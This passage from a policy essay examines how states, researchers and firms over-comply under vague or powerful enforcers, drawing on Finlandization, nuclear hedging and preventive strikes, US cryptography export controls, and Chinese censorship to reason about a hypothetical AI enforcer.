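The Danish political scientist Hans Mouritzen tried to explain such behavior in general terms in his book *Finlandization* (1988), which is mainly about Denmark and Sweden before and during the Second World War. Underdal's review of the book, *Hans Mouritzen* (1991), describes its central idea, adaptive acquiescence. A government that acquiesces accepts that it will lose more than it gains in dealings with a stronger power, in order to preserve what matters most to it, such as its autonomy or territory.

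Gilley (2010), in *How the Finlandization of Taiwan Benefits US Security*, stresses Mouritzen's distinction between a Finlandized state and a puppet state. Unlike a puppet government, which cannot choose what to concede, a Finlandized one makes concessions voluntarily to keep important parts of its independence, and tells itself that it is following a principled neutrality. Because the stronger power is so close, vague threats are enough to influence it.

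In Mouritzen's theory, acquiescence varies with the level of international tension and the balance between the power receiving the concessions and its rival. He derived seven hypotheses and tested them on the wartime cases. The cases substantially supported some of them, but in several instances governments did not behave as he expected. He explained these failures partly by inertia, and listed eighteen kinds of factor that can delay or prevent a change of policy. With so many factors available, the theory could probably explain almost any case afterwards. Inertia does fit the Finnish record, though, because Finland's caution outlasted much of the danger that had produced it.

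The balance of power also mattered in Finland. Ekedahl thought the Finns had more room to assert themselves because Moscow was courting Western Europe and did not want to undermine that effort by bullying a neutral neighbor. A global enforcer would have no rival and no comparable group of states to win over.

Underdal questioned whether governments choose a pattern of acquiescence or only the many small decisions that add up to one. Finland's experience suggests that they can choose the first concessions and then lose track of how much they have conceded overall. Each concession had a practical justification, and as the concessions accumulated, most Finns stopped noticing problems that were obvious to outsiders.

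Pesu and Forsberg, in *The Finlandization of Finland*, distinguish Finlandization as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified form of the phenomenon, from the historical model that Finland provided. Arter cites them for the view that Finlandization was a political culture that spread through all of society, but adds that by no means all Finns accepted the official story of friendship with the Soviet Union. The Finnish Rural Party, whose leader detested Kekkonen, made large gains in the 1970 parliamentary election.

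### Habits after the Soviet collapse

The Finns had learned to anticipate Soviet authority, which disappeared in 1991. Arter argues that their habit of deference survived it, and calls this survival post-Finlandization. In January 1991, Soviet forces killed 14 people while seizing the broadcasting center in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, which had declared its independence. President Koivisto called the matter an internal Soviet affair. He also sent a letter to the chairman of the Left Alliance, the successor to the communist-led alliance, reprimanding the party for interfering. Sweden's foreign minister had meanwhile written to Moscow to express regret, and Finnish demonstrators were calling on Koivisto to resign.

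Russia remained a delicate subject long afterwards. When the defense minister, Jyri Häkämies, said in 2007 that Finland's three main security challenges were "Russia, Russia and Russia", the president and the prime minister distanced themselves from the speech. Public support for joining NATO hardly moved between 1998 and 2021, never rising above 28% in regular surveys. It reached 76% in a May 2022 poll, less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Parliament voted 188 to 8 in favor of applying, and Finland joined in April 2023.

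Finland's long reluctance to join NATO is doubtful evidence of an old habit. Russia was still a powerful neighbor, and staying outside the alliance was a reasonable way to keep relations with it stable. Many Finns also disliked NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999. The sudden change in 2022 could mean that Finns had shed a habit, or equally that they had been weighing a risk all along and now saw that it had grown.

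According to Arter, the director of the Finnish foreign policy institute, a research body linked to parliament, revealed in 2022 that its researchers had worried about losing their funding if they criticized Russia too openly. A report on Russia's actions in Crimea and Ukraine in 2014 never appeared because some thought the word "invasion", though accurate, was too strong, and the researchers who wrote the report refused to remove it. By then Finland had belonged to the European Union for almost twenty years.

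## States that stop short of nuclear weapons

The Finns often gave up things their treaty with Moscow allowed, but some governments have used nearly all the freedom that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves them. The treaty, in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear members may still enrich uranium and reprocess spent reactor fuel for peaceful purposes, but they must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of it goes missing.

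These permitted activities are also most of the work of making a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a few percent for most power reactors and about 90% for a weapon, and the same centrifuges can do both. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, which can go into reactor fuel or a warhead. The political scientist George Quester pointed out in 1972 that a state could stockpile plutonium before designing a bomb, and so truthfully deny that it was working on one. It could then leave the treaty on three months' notice.

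### Waiting near the limit

In the 1960s many people expected dozens of countries to build nuclear weapons. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite asked why this had not happened, and part of his answer was that some governments had settled for what he called nuclear hedging. A hedging state does not build a weapon but keeps, or at least appears to keep, a workable option of building one with its own technology within several weeks to a few years. This is also called threshold hedging.

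Levite thought the greatest attraction of hedging was its effect on other states. A state that could soon have a bomb may deter its enemies and gain leverage over its friends, above all the United States. To get these benefits, it has to let them see how close it is to having one.

Any country with an advanced nuclear industry moves closer to a bomb, even if it doesn't want one. Bowen and Moran (2014), in *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, call this physical closeness latency, and define hedging as "nuclear latency with intent". Intent is hard to establish because a treaty member can hardly announce that it is keeping a weapons option open. Bowen and Moran look for it in a program's technical details, in politicians' public statements about the program, and in the diplomacy that defends it abroad.

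Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguished hedging from three ways of pursuing a bomb: sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit, in which a major power tolerates the program. In his later book, which Shaw (2022) reviewed in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, he predicts which course a state will take. A state that faces no acute threat to its security develops the technology but makes no definite plan (technical hedging). A threatened state with a great power's formal promise of protection prepares to build a bomb in case the promise fails (insurance hedging). A threatened state with no protector waits until its politicians agree that they want a weapon (hard hedging). MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Brazil as an example of technical hedging and Sweden as one of hard hedging.

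Once a state's politicians agree to build a bomb, it will sprint for one if nobody can stop it, or build one under a major power's protection if that power finds it useful. Other states will hide their programs. Narang expects hiding to be common in future because most of the countries that might still want a bomb are weak enough for others to stop them.

### Japan's open plants and Iran's exposed ones

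Japan is the usual example of a hedger that keeps its facilities open to inspection. It ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 and has complied with its inspection agreement since it took effect in 1977. Japan owns about 45 tons of plutonium, eight of them in Japan, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* (2026). Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimated for that article that Japan could assemble a uranium weapon in six months to a year and would probably need up to two years for a plutonium weapon.

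The Japanese government has studied whether to build nuclear weapons at least twice, once in secret after China became a nuclear power in the mid-1960s and again in 1995, during a crisis over North Korea's program. Both assessments recommended relying on American protection instead. Japanese leaders still raise the option when they feel insecure, and according to Shaw's account of Narang's book, Washington has responded each time by reaffirming its promise to defend Japan. Samuels and Schoff, in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, describe the policy as hedged dependence on the United States. Llewelyn Hughes doubts that Japan ever adopted hedging as a national strategy, and thinks its officials have only kept the formal barriers to a bomb surmountable.

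Iran has had no such protector, and its inspection record is much worse. In 2002 the world learned of undeclared facilities at Natanz and Arak, and the IAEA later found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran reportedly suspended work specific to weapons in 2003 but kept building centrifuges. By April 2015 it had installed about 19,000, far more than it needed, since its only power reactor ran on foreign fuel. In 2005 the former president Hashemi Rafsanjani said that once Iran mastered the fuel cycle it would need nothing else, because its neighbors would draw the proper conclusions.

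In *Living with nuclear hedging*, Bowen and Moran (2015) found that Iranian politicians of every faction wanted nuclear progress but had not agreed on whether to build a weapon. Evidence of a military program would also have exposed the regime to attack. Hedging let the regime advance its nuclear program without settling the disagreement or giving its enemies that evidence.

Israel had declared a red line for Iran's stock of enriched uranium, and Iran carefully stayed below it until the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013. The treaty contains no such figure. The UN Security Council had ordered Iran to stop its most sensitive nuclear work altogether, but Iran rejected the resolutions as illegitimate. It therefore defied the stricter limit, which had the force of international law, and observed a looser one that a hostile state had set and might enforce by bombing. This is some evidence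 that a clear limit backed by a credible threat can restrain a determined state, at least for a while. Iran was still far from overcomplying, since it used the room that the Israeli limit left.

### Iraq in 1981

A preventive strike destroys the means of making a weapon before the weapon exists. Israel struck Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the IAEA was inspecting it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* records that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin justified it by saying that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced three, four or five bombs and that Israel would have been lost. Begin set his limit at an enemy's ability to make bombs later, and he judged that Iraq had crossed it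 with a reactor the treaty allowed.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons program. The attack also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and the program was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had not meant to make plutonium for bombs at Osirak. It wanted the know-how it would need if it ever acquired a larger reactor without inspectors. Begin was wrong about the reactor's purpose, but he had some reason to suspect that Iraq was keeping open the option of building a bomb.

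The Iraqi sources are good evidence that the program became more determined and more secret after the raid, but they don't show what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran, which gave it another reason to want a bomb. The secrecy is easier to attribute to the raid, since a government that has just lost an inspected reactor has little reason to put the next one under inspection. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, some escaped damage partly because the Americans did not know where they were, or that they existed.

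### Syria in 2007

Syria had gone further than Iraq and was hiding its reactor. It was building the plant at al-Kibar with North Korean help and had not declared it to inspectors. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but declined because he expected a severe backlash if the United States attacked a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification. Israel then destroyed the reactor in September 2007, before it began operating. Israel had not announced a limit beforehand and did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018.

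Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. Few governments criticized Israel. There is no public evidence that Syria tried again, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult.

Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that the result of a strike depends on how much the target has already built. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find a supplier. One that has mastered the whole fuel cycle can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives it a new reason to do so. States in between might rebuild or give up. This is a sensible hypothesis, but it does not easily explain why Iraq and Syria responded so differently to Israeli strikes. Fuhrmann points out that both depended on a single main facility at the time, and that neither was about to build a weapon.

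### Iran since June 2025

Iran had mastered enrichment long before anyone attacked its plants. In 2015 it accepted strict limits in an agreement with six powers. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium almost to weapons grade. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, which made the visit impossible. The United States joined the attack, and over twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running.

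The attackers had named more than one limit. When the bombing began, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had started taking steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons. The American director of national intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. American negotiators had been demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium entirely, which went well beyond what the treaty required. An Iranian official trying to work out how much enrichment was safe could have found support for several answers, including that no amount was safe.

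A second war began on February 28, 2026, and Iran's nuclear facilities came under attack again. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst quoted by the Korea Economic Institute, thinks Iran had chosen the worst possible position because it was close enough to a weapon to give others grounds for attacking but unwilling to build one, which might have deterred them. He is persuasive about the danger of stopping where Iran did, but it is doubtful that going on would have been safer, because a state is most vulnerable after others see it moving toward a weapon and before it has one that works.

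The IAEA has not been able to return to the bombed sites since June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on November 19 that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. Iran has not told the agency what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to its confidential November report, seen by Reuters.

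At a UN Security Council meeting in October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi urged Iran to let inspectors in immediately and called access its legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied to similar complaints in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Inspectors' findings can help an attacker choose targets, so Iran has a military reason to refuse access even if it has nothing new to hide. The refusal alone therefore doesn't show whether Iran is building a bomb.

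Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in late November 2026. Some members of its parliament want to leave, and one submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw in September, arguing that after two rounds of attack, membership brought Iran nothing but harm. Another, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, answered that Iran would stay, on instructions from higher officials, as the Egyptian news site Veto (2026) reported in *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*. He thinks Iran should withdraw only when it possesses a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal in parliament could harm the country further.

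The pressure to leave the NPT had not faded two months later. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) quotes a senior lawmaker in its title. On November 23, the head of a parliamentary committee said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО* (2026).

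Ardestani does not speak for the government, but his argument is a clear case of anticipated reaction. He would keep Iran in the treaty because of what its enemies might do if it left, and only until it had the weapon the treaty forbids. Formal compliance of this kind is poor evidence of whether a limit has changed what anyone wants.

In a 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer warned that an attack on a country as advanced as Iran could speed up its pursuit of a bomb. She also warned that strikes can drive a program underground and give the rest of the world a false sense of security. The strikes on Iran undoubtedly set back its ability to enrich uranium, but outsiders now have much less chance of finding out whether they also persuaded its leaders to build a weapon.

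### Whom states choose to attack

Attacks on nuclear facilities depended on more than the treaty's rules, so other governments could not rely on those rules alone to stay safe. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies diverged. The prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the same data and got the same estimate for past conflict, which confirms the calculation but does not test the theory on new cases.

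The study also found no sign that fear of international condemnation held attackers back, but individual decisions suggest otherwise. Bush gave such a reason for leaving the Syrian reactor alone, and Fuhrmann himself writes that India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but refrained partly because it expected international condemnation. Perhaps condemnation matters mostly when a government already has a plan and must decide whether to use it, an effect that a study of what makes states interested in attacking could miss.

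None of the three factors concerns how much uranium the target had or whether it had broken the treaty. Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack its reactors. Iraq lost a reactor that was under inspection. A government can obey every rule and still be in danger if the enforcer is worried about who that government is. An AI enforcer with no history of war and no rivals might judge every government by the same test, but governments that had learned from the nuclear cases would want proof before relying on that.

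### Why fear did not produce overcompliance

Iraq, Syria and Iran all had reason to fear an attack, but none of them stayed well clear of anything that might offend, as the Finns did. Part of the explanation must be what they stood to gain. Publishing *The Gulag Archipelago* would not have made a Finnish publisher any safer from Moscow. But acquiring a nuclear weapon may make a government much safer from the state that threatens it, so the same threat both discourages it from approaching the limit and gives it a reason to cross that limit. Japan can refrain from building nuclear weapons because an ally protects it, and it can use the option of building them to keep that protection firm.

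A state also has to believe that it can hide its work without being caught. A Washington Institute analysis distinguishes "sneak-out", in which a state makes bomb material at a secret plant, from "creep-out", in which it slowly increases production at plants that inspectors visit. Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran all tried to sneak out and were caught before they succeeded. Any state that was never caught would be missing from this list, so it does not prove that hiding always fails. North Korea later left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United States had considered attacking its facilities in 1994 but held back, partly because of the likely military losses.

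A superintelligent enforcer would probably be much harder to deceive than the IAEA, and it would have less to fear from retaliation. Threshold hedging would also lose some of its appeal, because an unfinished weapon deters enemies only if they think its owner could finish it, and they wouldn't think so if the enforcer reliably prevented the last step. Governments might still hedge in case the enforcer broke down or fell under a rival's control. They would then have good reason to take their preparations as far as the mandate allowed but no further. The enforcer would have to tolerate this or intervene earlier, and intervening earlier would make everyone else less sure where the limit was.

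Countries that have explored getting nuclear weapons are also a poor guide to the rest. Shaw objects that Narang's theory covers only these countries, so it cannot account for the majority of treaty members, which have never explored the option. Some of that majority may be overcomplying, for example by forgoing lawful enrichment to avoid suspicion. Others have no use for enrichment or find it cheaper to buy fuel abroad. An outside observer sees the same behavior in both cases. The same problem arises with Friedrich's officials and their untested guesses about the public.

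There is even less evidence on enforcement. Nuclear sites have been attacked more than a dozen times since 1941, but mostly during wars that had other causes. In 2011 Braut-Hegghammer counted only three attacks aimed specifically at a nuclear program, one of them the Allied campaign against a heavy water plant in Nazi-occupied Norway. Attacks on Iran's program since then add one more country. The comparison between Japan and Iran is also weak evidence. Japan had a powerful protector, a clean inspection record and a democratic government, and Iran had none of these, so we cannot tell from these two cases which condition made the difference.

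## American cryptography research under export controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects bank transfers and online purchases as well as military orders. Developing a new method may take only a mathematician and a computer, whereas a nuclear weapons program needs reactors or centrifuges, which inspectors can visit. Until the 1970s the American government kept the most advanced encryption methods secret. When university researchers began to publish their own, the government's main legal means of restraining them was its rules on weapons exports.

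Americans needed a license to export anything on the State Department's Munitions List, which included tanks, body armor, and software that could keep information secret. The rules also covered "technical data" about such software. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the ultimate goal was to keep strong cryptography away from foreign targets of American eavesdropping. Americans could sell and use any encryption at home. But in 1980 the State Department reminded the public in a newsletter that even an academic talk or informal discussion could require approval if it disclosed technical data to foreigners. The newsletter exempted basic theory but not algorithms with an "advanced cryptologic application". Universities and companies were often unsure whether they could legally teach cryptography to foreign graduate students.

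### A letter before a conference

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, warning that it and its authors might face prosecution for publishing work on cryptography. The society was about to hold a symposium at which Martin Hellman of Stanford and his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig had papers. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress scholarship, and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

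Hellman had already asked the NSA which areas of research to avoid, and its staff would not tell him, according to a history by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, and told Hellman that the university would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. The students at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families they let Hellman present the papers while they stood beside him on the stage. The letter, which an employee had sent without authority, affected only who gave the talks. Nobody was prosecuted.

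The government did act against two inventions. It forbade George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to disclose an encryption device he had tried to patent. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about a voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public outcry, and officials lifted them in 1978.

Inman wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research, but the idea had no chance in Congress. A study group that included the NSA's general counsel then proposed that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers when they submitted them to journals. Authors could ignore the agency's objections. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. Inman recalled that the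 system broke down after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied, but in 1996 the National Research Council described it as still in effect.

The council found no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. A chilling effect is overcompliance in speech, inquiry or research out of fear of being punished or watched. The low number of objections only partly supports that finding, because the NSA could count only the papers it received, not the projects that nobody started.

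### Four people who wanted to share code

Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and warned people not to use it outside the United States. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, and by 1993 Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation. The Justice Department dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges. In the National Research Council's account, officials' real concern was the number of users, since two copies abroad would do no harm but 20 million might. The regulations did not mention the number of users, so Zimmermann could not have learned of this concern by reading them.

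Philip Karn wanted to export the encryption programs printed in Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. In 1994 the State Department told him that he could export the book freely but that a diskette containing the same code was a "defense article". Karn sued. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing the department's decision, and it rejected his constitutional claims. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the printed code. The National Research Council saw some logic in the decision, because typing was an extra step at which an adversary could make mistakes.

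Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it as a paper, as source code (a program in human-readable form) and as instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a license for all three. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department conceded that the paper did not need one. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before publishing). New rules then replaced them, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about those by two votes to one. It objected that officials had "boundless discretion" to refuse a license.

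The court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but in 2003 Patel held that he lacked standing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department, which had taken over most licensing by then, told him in 1997 that its rules covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing code without a license, but he might need one for the electronic version. He also worried that he might not be able to admit foreign students to his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court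 of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the newly relaxed rules, without deciding whether national security could justify restricting such code.

### Research that people say they avoided

The evidence that researchers held back is testimony. Junger stated in Bernstein's case that fear of violating the rules had led him to censor his own publications. Bernstein's lawyers filed statements from more than a dozen other people, including several computer scientists. These statements are good evidence of some self-censorship, but they came from people helping one side of a lawsuit, and they cannot show how common it was.

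Open cryptography meanwhile grew quickly. The inventors of RSA, an encryption system now used across the internet, offered copies of their report in 1977 and received 7,000 requests. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers in the field in 1982. By 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit described it as a dynamic academic discipline. It might have grown faster without the controls, but growth on this scale is hard to reconcile with widespread fear. Researchers also resisted openly. Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, protested when the NSA offered to take over funding his work, and he got his grant from the civilian National Science Foundation instead. Several leading cryptographers supported Bernstein in court.

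The researchers had advantages that Finnish editors lacked. They could go to court, newspapers took their side, and officials seldom enforced the rules on technical data. Companies were more careful because they depended on the government for their next license. Some would speak to the National Research Council only in confidence, fearing that public criticism of the export rules might hurt a future application. The rules gave officials no authority over what companies said about policy, and the council did not report that anyone had been punished for criticism. But the companies' freedom to criticize was nominal, since they did not think they could safely use it. The council warned against taking the lack of protest as a sign of support.

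### Weak encryption at home

The effect on products is much easier to document. Mass-market software could leave the Munitions List fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows 2^40 possible keys, about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 a student at MIT found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second and could have tried them all in 15 days. Each additional bit doubles the work, so trying all 56-bit keys at that speed would have taken roughly 2,700 years.

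The 40-bit limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened the software that Americans used. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with keys of up to 128 bits, but it limited the online version to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Most American users chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with a 40-bit module worldwide. Americans could replace the module, but the National Research Council expected that many would not. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad and did not want to market and support two versions of their products. Even the FBI told the council that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products in the United States.

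Officials used this side effect deliberately. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration tried to influence the domestic market through export controls because there were no limits on domestic encryption and most companies wanted to avoid the cost of making a separate version for export. An authority with a narrow mandate can thus obtain results it has no power to order.

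Companies had a financial reason to sell Americans a 40-bit browser, even if they did not fear the government. They knew the exact limit and designed their products to meet it. Where the rules were vaguer, they were more cautious. One company removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including the exempt ones for checking users' identities. Another hesitated to build software from separate modules because officials might object that foreign customers could swap in stronger encryption. The government sometimes refused licenses for classified reasons it could not explain, and the NSA generally would not promise to approve a product that did not yet exist.

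Officials defended the system by pointing out that they approved nearly all applications. Companies replied that they did not apply when preliminary talks had gone badly. The system could therefore have restrained companies a great deal despite its high approval rate, just as an enforcer could restrain others without ever intervening.

### Work and sales that went abroad

Companies could legally avoid the controls by having foreigners do the work. An American firm could sell a product without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security, which sold the RSA system, announced in 1996 that it would help fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software. The council described these arrangements but had no measure of how much work had moved abroad. A government study in January 1996 found no foreign-made general-purpose software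 with encryption, so the shift may still have been small.

There is some evidence of lost sales. An industry association cited a survey that put known losses for 1993 at $160 million, but the council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. In one case, an American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. The encryption had nothing to do with human rights, but it was on the Munitions List, which the government used to impose sanctions as well as to protect its eavesdropping.

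### The relaxation, and the weak ciphers that survived it

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The government also eased controls on exports to financial institutions and on products with key recovery, which gives someone other than the user a way to unlock the data. In 1998 it relaxed the rules for 56-bit products generally and retreated from its demands for key recovery. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government announced in September 1999 that companies could export encryption of any strength to most users after a technical review, except in countries it classed as supporting terrorism. It published the new rules in January 2000. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, report that the industry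 saw the rules as a victory after a long struggle with the government.

Many servers still supported weak, export-grade encryption long after 2000, even though the rules that had produced it were gone. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a method of encryption. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which someone intercepting the connection tricked the server into using a 512-bit RSA key. Flawed browsers accepted the key even though they had not asked for it. The State Department had once set 512 bits as the maximum for RSA keys in easily exportable software, but by 2015 an attacker could break a 512-bit key in hours with rented computers. Logjam, disclosed that May, used a similar trick against another method of agreeing on keys, which Hellman and Whitfield Diffie had published in 1976.

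Both attacks endangered Americans as well as foreigners. Programmers and website operators share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the old methods. But the National Research Council noted in 1996 that organizations find it hard to replace software once other systems depend on it.

### Why a clearer rule would not have been enough

The export controls had a narrow purpose, but they affected much more because the same mathematics is used to encrypt military orders and credit card numbers. A ban on preparing mass-casualty attacks would raise the same difficulty in vaccine research. Officials could easily distinguish a book from a diskette, but that distinction had little to do with danger. The number of people using a program mattered more, but its author could not know that number before releasing it.

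Clearer rules and a trustworthy licensing office would probably have helped the company that removed its exempt features, and might have reassured Junger, but they would not have strengthened the browser that most Americans downloaded. Netscape understood the 40-bit limit, which reached people it did not cover because one version could go to everyone. Predictable limits can reduce overcompliance caused by fear, but a global enforcer that restricted one use of a common technology could still change the version that everyone else gets.

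## Writers, firms and scholars under vague prohibitions in China

Chinese writers with something sensitive to publish had no clear limit like the 40 bits that American software companies worked under. In a 2002 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, republished by ChinaFile, the American scholar of Chinese literature Perry Link compared the government's power of censorship to a giant anaconda coiled in a chandelier overhead. The snake normally lies still and doesn't need to make clear what it forbids. The people below have to decide for themselves what to avoid, and they make large and small adjustments that come to feel natural. Link said in a 2024 talk that the idea had grown out of his own unease when speaking to Communist Party officials, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

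The Soviet Union published handbooks of forbidden phrases and employed a large bureaucracy to enforce the bans. The Chinese Communist Party preferred to let writers and editors judge the risks themselves. Those who judged wrongly could lose their jobs or go to prison, but most writers and editors felt only a dull wariness that they eventually took for granted.

In 2001 China arrested two sociologists, Gao Zhan and Li Shaomin, during research trips and accused them of spying by collecting "internal" documents, which other scholars used routinely and some bookstores sold. Link argued that if the authorities had explained what Gao did wrong, her colleagues could have checked whether their own work was similar, and few would have cut it back. Without an explanation, anything they did themselves might have been the reason for her arrest. A young professor who studied the Tang dynasty, which ended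 in 907, canceled her trip. She did not expect her topic to cause trouble, but she did not know whether her friends or her itinerary might.

Her caution made sense because the party, unlike an enforcer with a narrow mandate, claims authority over nearly everything. But Link's evidence came largely from his own circle, and he admitted he was guessing when he wrote that a record number of overseas Chinese scholars had probably canceled trips that summer.

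### Stories about people who went too far

Very few Chinese journalists go to prison. In *Pressing Back*, Hassid (2010) compared 30 jailed journalists with more than 173,000 registered ones, or about one in 5,800. He spent 14 months interviewing news workers and others, and found that the party's Central Publicity Department generally judged stories after publication. Even editors with decades of experience could misjudge what it would accept.

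Rachel Stern and Hassid extended the question to lawyers in *Amplifying Silence* (2012). Punishment, prison and violence affected far fewer than 1% of either profession, so they asked what kept everyone else in line. Part of their answer was "control parables", stories about people who went too far that teach listeners to be careful. For example, a lawyer loses her license, and her colleagues try to work out which case or remark was to blame. Most of these explanations are the professionals' own speculation. They can encourage boldness as well as retreat, since a story about why one person got into trouble also suggests what others can still get away with.

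The Beijing playwright Chen Si'an told ChinaFile that the authorities did not allow one of her plays to open. The theater guessed that the parts about a pandemic were the problem. If that guess spreads, other playwrights may avoid writing about pandemics even if it is wrong. Like the Finnish editors who dropped harmless articles, they would then not find out that the subject was safe.

Stern and Hassid found few control parables online because people did not want to discuss crackdowns where the government was watching. People therefore share these stories mostly in conversation, which makes them hard to check. People under an enforcer that rarely acted would have few real cases to discuss, but they could still tell such stories about a canceled project or an unexplained delay. They would have less scope to invent explanations if the enforcer published its reasons for each intervention.

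### Companies that censor on the government's behalf

The Chinese government leaves much of the censorship of social media to the companies that run the sites, and it can fine them or shut them down if they fail to comply. Because the prohibitions are vague, the companies have to guess which posts to delete. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reports that individual sites employ up to 1,000 censors. A site loses almost nothing by deleting a harmless post but could be shut down for keeping a prohibited one, so it has good reason to delete anything doubtful.

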